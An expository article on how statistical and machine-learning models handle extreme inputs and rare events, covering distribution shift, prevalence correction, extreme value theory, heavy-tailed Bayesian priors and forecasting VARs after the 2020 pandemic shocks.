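# How predictive models should respond to extreme inputs and rare events

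## Generative and discriminative models, and what can make an input extreme

A predictive model takes an input, x, and returns a prediction of an outcome, y. Statisticians and engineers fit such models to past examples and then apply them to new cases. Hospital risk calculators, flood forecasts and spam filters all work this way. Most new inputs resemble something in the training data, but some lie far from all of it. Suppose a grid operator predicts daily electricity demand from the afternoon temperature. The training data cover ten summers in which the temperature never exceeded 38 °C, and tomorrow's forecast is 43 °C. The model must then predict demand at a temperature at least 5 °C above any in its training data.

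The model could extend the trend of the hottest days, since air conditioners draw more power as the heat rises. It could hold demand at its 38 °C level, assuming every air conditioner is already running. It could also fall back on average summer demand, give a very wide range, or return no number. The data contain no day hotter than 38 °C, so they can't rule out any of these answers. The prediction therefore depends on assumptions, some of which the modeller wrote down and others that were built into the software.

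### Two ways to model the same data

A generative model describes how inputs and outputs arise together. It specifies the joint distribution p(x, y), usually in two pieces: p(y), which gives how common each outcome is, and p(x | y), which gives the inputs to expect when the outcome is y. Predictions follow by Bayes' rule:

p(y | x) = p(x | y) p(y) / p(x), where p(x) is the sum of p(x | y) p(y) over all outcomes y.

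A discriminative model learns p(y | x) directly, or a summary of it such as a single best guess f(x). It does not model p(x), so it provides no information about whether an input is ordinary or unusual.

Generative and discriminative models often come in matched pairs. If each class of a two-class problem produces normally distributed measurements with the same spread, Bayes' rule gives a p(y | x) of exactly the form that logistic regression, a standard discriminative method, fits directly. In *On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers*, Ng and Jordan (2001) compared logistic regression with its generative partner, naive Bayes, which treats the input's features as independent within each class. With unlimited data, logistic regression does at least as well. Naive Bayes can get close to its own limit, which may be worse, with far fewer examples. Under some conditions, the number of examples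 it needs grows with the logarithm of the number of features, while logistic regression needs a number proportional to the number of features. Both results concern new cases from the training distribution, so they don't settle which kind of model to prefer for an extreme input such as 43 °C.

Suppose two equally common classes have normally distributed measurements with means 0 and 2 and a standard deviation of 1. Bayes' rule gives log odds of 2x − 2 for the second class, and logistic regression with plenty of data arrives at the same line. At x = 20 the log odds are 38, so both models are nearly certain of the second class. Only the generative model also includes the distribution of each class, which places 20 at 18 standard deviations above the nearer mean, so neither class plausibly produced it. But Bayes' rule divides by p(x), so the class probabilities don't show how unlikely the input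 is. Whoever uses the model has to check p(x) separately and decide what to do when it is tiny.

The word "generative" also has a looser use. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from data step by step, so it can start from pure noise and produce new samples. Journalists and engineers call this generative AI. But a diffusion model that takes today's weather and samples possible versions of tomorrow's is discriminative in the terms used here, because it models p(y | x). It represents a whole distribution of outcomes rather than a single best guess, but it has no p(x), so it cannot be used to detect that today's weather is itself unprecedented.

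*Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (Li, Kumar and Pathak, 2025) uses diffusion models of p(x | y), where x is an image and y its class, to classify images. The method adds noise to an image, estimates that noise once for each candidate class, and picks the class with the smallest error, which stands in for the highest p(x | y). In one test, the task is to decide whether the person in a photograph has blond hair. Blond men are rare in the training set, so classifiers tend to use sex as a shortcut. On the group with the lowest accuracy, ordinary discriminative training reached 50.5% and the generative classifier 69.4%. A discriminative baseline that rebalances the classes reached 68.9%, so most of that gain did not require a generative model. The advantage over ordinary training was much larger on a bird-recognition benchmark, 79.4% against 32.2%, but on a text benchmark the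 generative classifier lost about eleven points of accuracy on ordinary cases. These tests cover rare combinations of familiar features, and inputs beyond the range of the data are harder for both kinds of model.

### What a neural network assumes

*Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin, 2026) says that neural networks "make almost no assumptions on the data-generating process" and that this flexibility "results in arbitrary behavior wherever information is missing". The first claim is accurate about mathematical form, since training a network doesn't require specifying that demand rises in a straight line with temperature, or that a thermometer's errors follow a normal distribution. It is less accurate about where the data come from.

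Training picks the function f that makes the average error on the training set small:

(1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where ℓ, the loss function, puts a price on each error. A low average on past cases is a reason to expect low error on future ones only if both come from the same distribution. The statistician Breiman (2001), who championed such "algorithmic" methods against his own profession's habit of writing down a model first, named this as the one assumption in their theory: independent draws from a single unknown distribution. It is one assumption, but a large one, and a heatwave in a changing climate may break it. The mathematical guarantees usually ask for still more. Engelke and colleagues note that they typically require bounded data, or tails about as thin as those of a normal distribution, which leaves out many of the quantities whose extremes people worry about.

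The loss function brings in a further choice, since it determines which feature of the outcome's distribution the model aims at. With squared error the target is the conditional mean. Write m for the average of Y given x, and let c be any prediction. Then

E[(Y − c)² | x] = E[(Y − m)² | x] + (m − c)²,

because the cross term, 2(m − c) E[Y − m | x], is zero. The first term on the right does not depend on c, and the second vanishes only at c = m.

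The choice of loss matters a good deal for rare events. Suppose that on days like today the damage from flooding is zero with probability 99% and 1,000 with probability 1%. The best prediction under squared error is the mean, 10, an amount of damage that never happens. Under absolute error it is the median, 0. The quantile loss penalizes guessing too high and too low differently, and at the 99.5% level the best prediction is 1,000. Each prediction is correct for its loss, so a model trained on squared error that never forecasts a disaster may still be predicting what it was trained to predict.

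Where there are no data, a network's predictions depend on the loss and the architecture (the arrangement of its layers and units). Many different functions fit any data set about equally well. Breiman trained a small network 100 times on simple three-dimensional data, changing only the random starting weights, and found 32 distinct solutions with roughly the same error on test data. Such solutions need not agree away from the data. Some methods have their behaviour there built in. A random forest, for example, averages the training outcomes that its decision trees look up, so it can never predict more than the largest outcome in its training set. The operator who uses one at 43 °C assumes, perhaps without noticing, that demand will not exceed the highest level in the training data.

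The evidence is mixed on whether deep networks respond arbitrarily to extreme inputs. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) trained image and text models on eight datasets and tested them on inputs less and less like the training data. The outputs tended to drift towards a constant, often close to the best prediction one could make without seeing the input. Unfamiliar inputs produced weaker signals in the later layers, so the network's fixed terms came to dominate the output.

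The constant depends on the loss. A classifier trained in the usual way drifts towards the overall class frequencies. Kang and colleagues also trained networks to predict rewards: +1 for naming the right class, −4 for naming a wrong one, and 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common classes, the average reward for naming any one of them is 0.1 − 3.6 = −3.5, so a network that relies on these averages will abstain. It does so because of the reward scheme, which a person chose. The drift has exceptions, including adversarial inputs, which someone has constructed to mislead the network, and Kang and colleagues do not claim to know exactly when it occurs. Still, "arbitrary" seems best understood as unrelated to the truth. An engineer may well be able to predict what a network will do far from its training data, but this doesn't ensure that the output is correct.

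### Three kinds of shift

If a model is used on data from a different distribution than its training data, the right response depends on which part of the joint distribution has changed. The joint distribution p(x, y) can be factored as p(x) p(y | x) or as p(y) p(x | y), and the standard kinds of shift follow from these two factorizations.

Under covariate shift, p(x) changes but p(y | x) does not. For example, when a clinic opens a branch in a retirement town, its patients are older on average, but a 75-year-old with given symptoms has the same risk as before. The correct prediction at each x stays the same as long as the new inputs lie inside the support, the set of inputs that the training distribution can produce. A fitted model may still do worse, and *Shift Happens* (2021) points out that only a classifier that already gives the ideal answer everywhere is safe. If a model predicts poorly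 for 75-year-olds because it saw few of them in training, its average error rises when they become more common. Retraining can help if each patient in the original data is weighted by the ratio of the new p(x) to the old one, which gives older patients more weight. This ratio is undefined for inputs outside the support, where the old p(x) is zero.

Concept shift is a change in p(y | x). For example, if a new drug halves the death rate among patients with the same symptoms, the old relation between symptoms and death no longer holds. Reweighting the old data cannot correct for this, so the modeller needs either new cases with known outcomes or an assumption about what has stayed the same, such as that the drug cuts every patient's risk by the same fraction. New inputs without outcomes may not reveal the shift, because p(x) may not have changed.

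In label shift, p(y) changes while p(x | y) stays fixed, which reverses the roles of x and y in covariate shift. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (2021) gives the example of a disease outbreak. The disease produces the same symptoms as before, but more people have it, so a patient with those symptoms is more likely to have the disease. The classifier's output should therefore change even though the input is the same.

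### Correcting for a new prevalence

The correction for label shift is exact and short. It multiplies the odds (the probability of the outcome divided by the probability of its absence) by the ratio of the new prior odds to the old:

new odds = old odds × (new prior odds / old prior odds).

Suppose a classifier is trained on equal numbers of ill and healthy people, as is common in medical research, and then used in a population where 1% are ill. If it gives someone a 90% probability of disease, that is odds of 9 to 1, based on prior odds of 1 to 1. The prior odds in the new population are 1 to 99, so the corrected odds are 9 to 99, or 1 to 11, and the correct probability is 1/12, about 8.3%.

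Counting people confirms this. Of 10,000 people, 100 are ill and 9,900 are healthy. A result that indicated a 90% probability of illness in the balanced sample is nine times as common among the ill as among the healthy. If it occurs in 9% of the ill and 1% of the healthy, then 9 ill people and 99 healthy people have it, so the probability that someone with this result is ill is 9 out of 108, or 8.3%. A patient with this result is probably healthy, but is more than eight times as likely to be ill as a person picked at random, which may be reason enough for a second test.

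Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker give the same rule for any number of classes in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*. One multiplies each class's probability by its new prevalence divided by its old one, then rescales the results to sum to one. The step is easy to see in a generative model, because p(y) is a separate component that one can replace. *Generative vs. Discriminative modeling under the lens of uncertainty quantification* (2024) describes this prior as explicit in generative models and implicit in discriminative ones, and links the difference to discriminative models' trouble with unbalanced data.

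The new prevalence is often unknown. Saerens and colleagues estimate it from the new inputs alone. Their procedure starts from the training prevalence, corrects every prediction, averages the corrected probabilities to get a better estimate of the prevalence, and repeats until the estimate stops changing. They tested it on artificial data with a network trained on two equally common classes. When the first class made up only 10% of the new cases, the procedure estimated its share at 14.7% on average. Correcting the outputs with that estimate raised accuracy from 90.1% to 93.6%, compared with 94.0% if the true prevalence had been used.

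So a rough estimate recovered most of the benefit. But the method relies on the classifier's original probabilities being roughly right, and *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) warns that they are often over-confident and need calibrating before the correction. If the 90% above should have been 80%, the corrected figure should be 3.9% instead of 8.3%, so a ten-point error in the balanced sample more than doubles the estimated risk.

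Prevalence also affects a classifier's measured performance. *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023), which draws on 30 medical image tasks, describes a classifier that correctly identifies 80% of malignant cases and 90% of benign ones. With equal numbers of each, it scores 0.70 on the Matthews correlation coefficient, a common summary on which 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. The same classifier scores 0.56 when one case in ten is malignant.

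*Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (Jaspers, Caetano and colleagues, 2026) reports on a competition in which eleven teams built detectors for early cancerous growths in Barrett's oesophagus, a condition of the gullet that raises the risk of cancer. The organisers scored the detectors on 100 normal images for each image with a growth, roughly the ratio doctors meet in routine check-ups. One of the scores was the share of alarms that are genuine when the detector's threshold is set to catch 90% of the growths, and this share was low for most entries.

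Some of that is arithmetic. At 100 to 1, a detector that catches 90% of growths and raises a false alarm on 10% of normal images is right in about 8% of its alarms. To be right half the time, it would have to cut its false-alarm rate to 0.9%. The label-shift correction would not have improved this score. With two classes, it moves every image's score up or down without changing their order, so the threshold that catches 90% of growths still flags the same images. The score therefore measures how well a detector separates the classes, not whether a team adjusted its probabilities for the low prevalence. The training and test images also differed in more than prevalence. The training images came from two hospitals and the test images from a wider group of centres, and some training images had compression marks that the test images lacked.

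### A rare draw, or an input from outside

All three kinds of shift involve a change in the distribution, but an input can be larger than anything in the training set even if the distribution stays the same. If yearly maximum temperatures were independent draws from one fixed distribution, then after 50 years of measurements the next year would have a 1 in 51 chance of setting a new record, because each of the 51 years is equally likely to have the highest value. The chance of at least one new record over the following 50 years would be one half. A model in long use is therefore likely to receive inputs beyond its training range.

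Such an input is a rare draw from the tail of the training distribution. An input outside the support is one the training distribution could never produce, such as a child's scan sent to a model trained only on adults, or a temperature in Fahrenheit sent to a model that expects Celsius. Engelke and colleagues distinguish the two cases by defining extrapolation separately for the population and for the data. Population extrapolation begins where the support ends, while data extrapolation begins where the sample becomes too thin to estimate from, which can happen well inside the support. Past temperatures alone are not enough to determine which case applies, since a highest value of 38 °C is compatible both with a hard limit just above 38 °C and with no limit.

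An outcome can also be extreme when the input is ordinary. A model may be trained on thousands of days like today and still have to estimate the level of damage that such a day exceeds once in 100,000 times. Its training data lacks the extreme outcomes needed to estimate that level directly.

Data alone cannot determine which model is right in a range where there are no data. Let f be any model that fits the demand data, and let g equal f up to 38 °C and f plus any constant above it. The two have the same training error. Ordinary validation cannot separate them either, because test days held back from the same ten summers were also no hotter than 38 °C. Choosing f over g requires other information, such as the physics of air conditioners, a limit on how sharply the demand curve can bend, or the capacity of the grid. For the tail of a distribution, by contrast, a general mathematical result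 can help.

### The generalized Pareto distribution

Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that deals with the largest and smallest values of a quantity. Its basic tool works on exceedances, the observations above some high threshold u. Under weak conditions, which most of the familiar distributions meet, exceedances approximately follow a generalized Pareto distribution (GPD):

P(X ≤ x | X > u) ≈ 1 − (1 + γ(x − u)/σ)^(−1/γ), for x ≥ u,

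where a negative value inside the main bracket counts as zero. The scale σ sets the unit in which exceedances are measured, and the shape γ determines how the tail ends.

If the shape γ is negative, the tail ends at the finite value u − σ/γ. If γ is zero, the formula becomes 1 − exp(−(x − u)/σ), and the probability of exceeding x falls exponentially. The normal distribution falls into this case. If γ is positive, the tail is heavy, and the probability of exceeding x falls roughly as x to the power −1/γ. The mean is infinite when γ is 1 or more.

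The table gives the chance that an observation already above the threshold exceeds it by more than 1, 3 or 10 times σ.

| Shape γ | More than 1σ | More than 3σ | More than 10σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 33% | 1.0% | impossible |
| 0 | 37% | 5.0% | 0.005% |
| 0.2 | 40% | 9.5% | 0.4% |

The three rows are hard to tell apart just above the threshold, where most of the exceedances lie. Of 50 exceedances, about 16 would pass 1σ in the first row and about 20 in the last, a difference that chance could easily produce. But no exceedance would pass 10σ in the first row, while about one in 22,000 would in the second and one in 243 in the third.

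To use the formula, a statistician picks the threshold, estimates σ and γ from the observations above it, and extrapolates to levels that no observation has reached. If u is the level that 5% of observations exceed, the level that 0.05% exceed lies 3.0σ above u for γ = −0.2, 4.6σ for γ = 0 and 7.6σ for γ = 0.2. A high threshold leaves few observations, which makes the estimates noisy, but a low one includes ordinary values to which the approximation does not apply.

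The GPD thus reduces an unlimited choice of tails to a choice of two numbers, but it assumes that the tail continues in the form it has begun to take and that the distribution does not change. The grid operator could use it to estimate how often the afternoon temperature will exceed 43 °C. Estimating demand on such a day requires a further assumption about how temperature and demand behave together in the tail. One such assumption is regular variation, which means that the joint tail keeps its form when rescaled.

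## One extreme measurement under normal and heavy-tailed assumptions

Assumptions about tails also determine what to conclude from a single odd measurement. Suppose a buoy measures how far the sea temperature is from its seasonal average. Before the reading, an oceanographer expects the true departure, θ, to lie near 0, with a scale of 1 °C. The thermometer's errors also have a scale of 1 °C. The reading, x, is 10 °C, so either the thermometer has failed or the water is extraordinarily warm. A generative model can attribute the reading mainly to either cause, or split it between them, depending on the tails of the prior for θ and of the error distribution.

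The posterior is the distribution of the departure θ given the reading x. It is proportional to the product of the prior, p(θ), which describes the departures to expect before any measurement, and the error distribution, p(x | θ).

### Three estimates from one reading

If both distributions are normal, the posterior is proportional to exp(−θ²/2) × exp(−(10 − θ)²/2). Its logarithm has zero slope where −θ + (10 − θ) = 0, so the most probable value is 5. The posterior is also normal, with a standard deviation of 0.71, and it would be just as narrow if the reading had been 0.1. Yet a true value of 5 requires both that the water is five scale units warmer than expected and that the thermometer is wrong by five units. The posterior still peaks there because the logarithm of a normal density falls with the square of the deviation. One deviation of 10 lowers it by 50, while two deviations of 5 lower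 it by only 25 in total.

Student's t distribution has heavier tails than the normal. Its density is proportional to (1 + z²/ν)^(−(ν+1)/2), where z is the deviation in scale units and ν is the number of degrees of freedom. The tails are heavier when ν is smaller. The distribution is Cauchy at ν = 1 and approaches the normal as ν grows. With 3 degrees of freedom, the chance of exceeding z falls roughly as z⁻³, which corresponds to a GPD shape of 1/3, and about one error in 940 would exceed 10 scale units. Such errors can arise if each error is normal but the scale varies from one measurement to the next.

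Suppose the prior is normal and the errors follow this t distribution. The logarithm of the posterior is then −θ²/2 − 2 log(1 + (10 − θ)²/3), plus a constant, and its slope is zero where

θ = 4(10 − θ) / (3 + (10 − θ)²).

The only solution is about 0.40, so the model treats the reading as a fault. The right-hand side measures how strongly the reading pulls the estimate away from 0. With normal errors, the pull would be 10 − θ, which grows with the gap between the reading and the estimate. With t errors, the pull peaks at 1.15 when the gap is 1.7, then weakens as the gap widens. A reading of 2.9 therefore moves the estimate further than a reading of 10.

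If the prior instead has the t distribution and the errors are normal, the same equation holds with θ and 10 − θ exchanged, so the most probable value is 9.60. Under these assumptions, a departure of ten units is rare but possible, whereas a thermometer error of that size is close to impossible.

The table gives the most probable value of θ for four readings. All t distributions have 3 degrees of freedom.

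| Prior | Errors | Reading 1 | Reading 3 | Reading 10 | Reading 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | 0.50 | 1.50 | 5.00 | 50 |
| Normal | t | 0.56 | 1.15 | 0.40 | 0.04 |
| t | Normal | 0.44 | 1.85 | 9.60 | 99.96 |
| t | t | 0.50 | 1.50 | 0.31 and 9.69 | 0.03 and 99.97 |

At a reading of 1, the choice of tail hardly matters. By 10 it determines the answer.

### When Bayesian inference rejects an outlier

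Statisticians call the study of such cases conflict resolution. *Simple proof of robustness for Bayesian heavy-tailed linear regression models* (2025) lists Dawid (1973) and O'Hagan (1979) among the first works in this area. Dawid and O'Hagan studied a location parameter, such as θ here, as an observation moves further and further from everything else.

Comparing two candidate values of θ shows why. With t errors, a reading of 10 is 1.5 times as probable if θ is 1 as it is if θ is 0. For a reading of 100, the ratio is only 1.04. As the reading becomes more extreme, it helps less to distinguish plausible values of θ, and the posterior approaches the prior. With normal errors, the ratio is about 13,000 at a reading of 10 and keeps growing as the reading increases. If instead the prior is heavy-tailed and the errors are normal, the prior is nearly flat around an extreme reading, so the posterior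 follows the reading.

O'Hagan and Pericchi (2012), in *Bayesian heavy-tailed models and conflict resolution*, review fifty years of such results. Normal models generally place the posterior at a compromise between the two sources of information, where it may conflict with both. With heavy-tailed models, the posterior typically follows one source and wholly or partly discounts the other as the conflict becomes extreme. Meeden and Isaacson (1977), in *Approximate Behavior of the Posterior Distribution for a Large Observation*, show that the posterior is then approximately normal around its most probable value for a class of models that includes normal errors of known scale, under some further conditions. With the t prior and a reading of 10, the posterior standard deviation is about 1.02, almost what the thermometer alone would give.

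A baseball example shows how a normal prior can pull a prediction too far towards the mean when the quantity really is extreme. Pericchi and Pérez (2025), in *Limiting the Shrinkage for the Exceptional by Objective Robust Bayesian Analysis*, reanalysed a classic data set on 18 batters in the 1970 season. The task was to predict each player's average for the rest of the season from his first 45 times at bat. Roberto Clemente hit 0.400 in those at bats, against a group mean of 0.265. A normal prior, which moves every player's average the same fraction of the way towards the mean, predicted 0.290 for Clemente. A Cauchy prior with the same quartiles predicted 0.314. He went on to hit 0.346.

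The normal prior's estimate for Clemente was 0.056 too low and the Cauchy prior's was 0.032 too low, while his early average was 0.054 too high. Widening the normal prior would not help, because it would weaken the pull on ordinary players by the same proportion. Over all 18 players, the Cauchy prior cut the squared prediction error by about 5%, a modest gain on a small data set, and Clemente became the standard example because the usual method failed on him. Pericchi and Pérez also tried a double exponential prior, whose log density falls in a straight line. Its pull on an extreme player stops growing but never fades, so it always affects the estimate but can move it only a limited distance from the player's average.

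Rejecting an outlier is harder when the scale of the errors is also unknown. Far from the data, a t density with scale σ and ν degrees of freedom is proportional to σ^ν, so each outlier multiplies the posterior by σ^ν. With 3 degrees of freedom, each outlier makes a doubled scale eight times as plausible as it would otherwise be. The outlier no longer shifts the estimated location, but it still inflates the estimated noise, which matters when someone re-estimates a model after a shock. *Theoretical properties of Bayesian Student-t linear regression* (2022) therefore calls the t model "partially robust".

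Desgagné obtained complete rejection by using tails that decay even more slowly, at a logarithmic rate. The rejection is complete only in the limit, as the outlier moves infinitely far away. Some non-Bayesian methods go further and apply a fixed penalty to every error beyond a cutoff, however large. *Reconciling Bayesian and frequentist approaches to robustness against outliers* (2024) shows that no proper probability model has tails of this form. A fixed penalty corresponds to a density that is constant beyond the cutoff, which cannot integrate to one.

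### Equally heavy tails

If prior and errors both follow the t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, neither source has a reason to give way. The posterior is proportional to

1 / [(3 + θ²)² (3 + (10 − θ)²)²].

The density has peaks at 0.31 and 9.69 and a trough at 5, where it is about 15% of its height at the peaks. One deviation of 10 is now more likely than two of 5, the reverse of the normal case. The density has two peaks only when the reading exceeds 2√3, or about 3.5. For smaller readings it has a single peak halfway between 0 and the reading, as with normal distributions.

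The posterior mean is still 5, by symmetry, but the probability that θ lies between 4 and 6 is only about 5%, compared with 84% under the all-normal model. An oceanographer who receives only the mean would not know that θ is very unlikely to be close to 5 under this model.

When the prior and the errors have slightly different tails, the posterior comes to favor one mode over the other only gradually as the reading grows. Suppose the prior has 5 degrees of freedom and the errors still have 3, so that the errors have the heavier tail. The posterior density at θ = 0 is then about 8 times that at θ = 10 for a reading of 10, and about 720 times that at θ = 100 for a reading of 100. The theorems about rejection describe the limit as the reading goes to infinity, and a real reading may be far from that limit. O'Hagan and Pericchi also warn that the available results do not begin to cover models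 as complex as those statisticians routinely use.

### What a network learns from readings and true values

A discriminative approach needs no explicit prior or error distribution. Suppose the oceanographer has a large archive in which a precise second instrument recorded the true departure alongside each buoy reading. She trains a network with squared error to predict the true departure from the reading. The conditional mean minimizes expected squared error, and in this case it is the posterior mean of θ under whatever process produced the archive. With enough pairs and a flexible enough network, the two approaches agree for readings that were common in the archive.

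If the process was normal throughout, the posterior mean is x/2 and the network learns that line, but the archive would contain no reading near 10. In QuantEcon's *Heavy-Tailed Distributions*, a million draws from a standard normal distribution all lie within 5 of zero. Each buoy reading is a normal departure plus a normal error, so the readings have a standard deviation of √2 and the largest of a million would be about 7. The network's output at 10 therefore depends on its architecture. A network that continues the line gives 5, which matches the normal model, though no training pair supports it. One that levels off at the edge of the data gives about 3.5, and one that drifts towards the average outcome gives something nearer 0.

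Heavy tails make such readings far more common. If either the departures or the errors follow the t distribution, more than 1,000 in a million readings exceed 10. A network trained on that many readings can learn to predict the posterior mean, which is about 0.41 if the archive has occasional faults and about 9.59 if it has genuine extremes. An archive of 1,000 pairs, however, would contain only about one reading that high, so the network would have almost nothing to learn from.

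A network trained with squared error also cannot reveal the two-peaked case, because it learns only the conditional mean. Whenever departures and errors have the same distribution, each accounts on average for half of the reading, so the network would learn the same line, x/2, whether the tails are light or heavy. In the two-peaked case, a reading of 10 means either a fault or a heatwave and rarely anything in between. To discover this, the oceanographer would need a network that predicts quantiles or a whole distribution, and enough extreme pairs to train it.

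### How far data can test the tail

The objection that the generative answers depend on a tail assumption the data barely test is largely right. In the buoy example, we cannot distinguish 0.40 from 9.60 using readings without true values, because in both cases a reading is the sum of a normal variable and a t variable, so the readings have the same distribution.

Even direct observations of the errors give little information about their tail. *The exact amount of t-ness that the normal model can tolerate* (Hjort, 2026) compares fitting a normal distribution with fitting a t distribution when the true distribution is a t with m degrees of freedom. In large samples, the normal fit is more precise for nearly every estimated quantity apart from the centre when m is at least 1.458√n, where n is the number of observations. With 100 observations that threshold is about 14.6, so the normal fit is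 more precise even if the true distribution is a t with 15 degrees of freedom.

The difference between normal errors and t errors with 15 degrees of freedom has a large effect at a reading of 10. With a normal prior, the most probable true value is about 1.6 for the t errors and 5 for normal errors. Hjort's comparison concerns fixed features of the distribution, such as its upper quartile, so it does not show that the difference is harmless for an observation this extreme.

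Estimating the degrees of freedom does not remove the difficulty. Hjort notes that the best-fitting value can be infinite, which gives a normal distribution, even when the data come from a t distribution. *A simulation study to compare reference and other priors* points out that the likelihood need not fall to zero as the degrees of freedom increase, so a Bayesian has to supply a prior that does. Heyde and Kou (2004) found that distinguishing exponential tails from power-law tails takes particularly large samples.

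Other measurements can help us choose between 0.40 and 9.60, though. Bailey (2016) analysed 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities in medicine, physics and other fields. Disagreements of more than five times the stated uncertainty were up to 100,000 times as frequent as a normal distribution would imply, and the differences fitted t distributions that were often almost Cauchy. Bailey (2018) reports that the differences for Newton's gravitational constant were very close to Cauchy. Hanson also found strong support for a t distribution in 99 measurements of the lifetimes of five elementary particles. These findings are good evidence against normal errors, but they don't show how often the quantities themselves are extreme, which also affects the choice.

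Fúquene, Cook and Pericchi make a similar point about clinical trials, where earlier studies may provide plenty of information about the centre and scale of a prior but very little about its tail. They conclude that the prior should have a heavy tail, so that Bayes' rule can discard the prior when it conflicts with the trial. Choosing a normal distribution also makes an assumption about the tail, and a much stronger one. Using a neural network only replaces that assumption with the ones in its architecture.

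A second measurement shows why heavy tails are often the safer choice. Suppose another thermometer, whose faults are independent of the first one's, also reads 10. With t distributions for the prior and both errors, the posterior density at 10 becomes about 1,200 times that at 0, so the two values are no longer tied. With a normal prior and t errors, the most probable value rises only from 0.40 to 0.84. Under that model, faults are still the better explanation for both readings, because the prior makes a departure of 10 even less plausible than two independent faults that happen to agree.

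## Economic forecasting models after March 2020

In the spring of 2020, extreme values entered the data that economic forecasters use to estimate their models, and every later data set will contain them. In the buoy example, by contrast, the oceanographer had settled on a model before the odd reading arrived.

The US unemployment rate rose by 10.3 percentage points in April 2020, to 14.7% (Beach, *Commissioner's Statement on the Employment Situation News Release*, 2020). It was the largest one-month change in a series that goes back to 1948. *April 2020 U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics Monthly Jobs Summary* (2020), by the staffing firm Robert Half, lists the official rates for the preceding months. From May 2019 to February 2020 the rate stayed between 3.5% and 3.7%, and its monthly changes had a standard deviation of about 0.1 points. March's rise of 0.9 points was therefore about 9 standard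 deviations, and April's about 100. Those ten months were unusually calm, so a longer period would give a smaller multiple, but April's rise would still be more than 30 standard deviations if the standard deviation were three times as large.

Measurement error made the April unemployment rate too low, so it can't explain the jump. Interviewers recorded many temporarily laid-off people as employed but absent from work. According to Beach, classifying them correctly would have added almost 5 percentage points to the rate, before seasonal adjustment. Other series also moved sharply. Carriero, Clark and colleagues (2022) note in *Addressing COVID-19 Outliers in BVARs with Stochastic Volatility* that payroll employment fell by about 15% in April, nearly 16 times the previous record decline. Real income rose by about 12% that month because the government sent people money.

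### How one month can dominate a regression

A vector autoregression, or VAR, predicts each of several economic variables from recent values of all of them. A VAR of unemployment and consumption, for example, has one equation that predicts next month's unemployment from past unemployment and past consumption, and a second equation that does the same for consumption. In general,

yₜ = C + B₁yₜ₋₁ + … + Bₚyₜ₋ₚ + εₜ,

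where yₜ lists the variables in month t, the forecaster estimates C and the coefficients B from past data, and εₜ is the month's shock, the part that the past does not predict. The standard version assumes normal shocks of constant size. To look further ahead, the forecaster feeds each prediction back in as an input. Each equation models only the outcome given the input, but chained together they give a joint distribution for the whole series after its starting values, so a VAR can also serve as a generative model of the series.

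Each month's outcome becomes an input for the following months, as many of them as the model has lags. This is how an extreme month does most of its damage to the coefficients. Take one variable with one lag, yₜ = b yₜ₋₁ + εₜ, measured in standard deviations from its average. The least-squares estimate is

b = Σ yₜyₜ₋₁ / Σ yₜ₋₁²,

which is an average of the ratios yₜ/yₜ₋₁ with weights proportional to yₜ₋₁². Suppose 400 ordinary months give 200/400 = 0.5. An average month follows, then a value of 100, then a value of −10. The pair (100, −10) adds −1,000 to the numerator and 10,000 to the denominator, so the estimate drops to −0.08. One pair now has 96% of the weight, and 33 years of evidence for 0.5 hardly count. The estimated size of a typical shock also rises, from about 0.9 to about 5, so forecasts for ordinary months get intervals nearly six times too wide.

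### Dropping the months

The simplest remedy is to leave the extreme months out of the estimation. In *Real-Time Forecasting with a (Standard) Mixed-Frequency VAR During a Pandemic*, Schorfheide and Song (2021) estimated an existing model of eleven US series on data from 1964 to January 2020. They published its forecasts every month from April 2020 to August 2021, so they could not tune the model with hindsight.

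The first forecasts were poor. At the end of April the model predicted that second-quarter GDP would fall by 2.8% and that the unemployment rate would be 5.2%. GDP actually fell by 9.4% and unemployment averaged 13.1%. Most of the available data ended in March, before the worst of the collapse, so a different estimation method would not have helped much. Professional forecasters, who had a week or two longer and could also read the news, came closer on GDP.

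The May forecasts were instead too pessimistic. The model predicted that GDP would stay 15% to 20% below its December 2019 level until the end of 2021, with unemployment above 13%. In fact, GDP regained its earlier level and unemployment fell below 6%. Schorfheide and Song had excluded April when estimating the coefficients, but the forecasts now started from data that included April, and the coefficients reflected decades in which recessions had faded slowly. Carriero and colleagues illustrate the difference between estimating coefficients and choosing a starting point with the one-variable model, where the forecast h months ahead is bʰyₜ. If b is 0.98, a 10-point jump in yₜ still adds 7.8 points to the forecast for a year later, however carefully the forecaster estimated b.

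Including the extreme months in the estimation data made the forecasts worse. In the median May forecast, GDP fell to more than 40% below its December 2019 level, compared with about 20% when the estimation data ended in January, and the intervals were much wider.

From July 2020, the unmodified model did about as well as the median professional forecaster. Its July forecasts of GDP and industrial production were accurate over the following year, but unemployment fell below the forecast's 90% interval. Both the model and the professionals missed the rise in inflation in 2021. Schorfheide and Song recommend dropping the data from March to June 2020 and keeping everything after that. Their evidence is seventeen overlapping forecasts of one recovery, which they compare by eye instead of with summary statistics.

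### Modelling a temporary jump in the shocks

Lenza and Primiceri (2020), in *How to estimate a VAR after March 2020*, keep the extreme months but assume that their shocks came from a wider distribution. They replace the shock εₜ with sₜεₜ. The scale factor sₜ is 1 before March 2020 and takes separate values, estimated from the data, in March, April and May. After that it declines towards 1 at a steady rate. Dividing the equation by sₜ gives a model whose shocks have constant variance, which a forecaster can fit in the usual way. A month with a large sₜ then has little influence on the coefficients.

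In the one-variable example, this divides the weight of the pair (100, −10) by the square of its scale factor. The table uses a factor of 20 and compares it with the two simpler choices.

| Treatment of the extreme pair | Its share of the weight | Estimate of b |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data (s = 1) | 96% | −0.08 |
| Larger shock (s = 20) | 6% | 0.46 |
| Dropped | 0% | 0.50 |

Lenza and Primiceri estimated volatility scale factors of about 17, 70 and 20 for March, April and May 2020. Their prior had to allow for values this large, so it gives a probability of 1/x that a factor exceeds x, a tail so heavy that the mean is infinite. Most earlier models of changing volatility estimate from past data how much volatility can change. If volatility has never more than doubled or tripled from one month to the next, such a model will have trouble accommodating a factor of 70.

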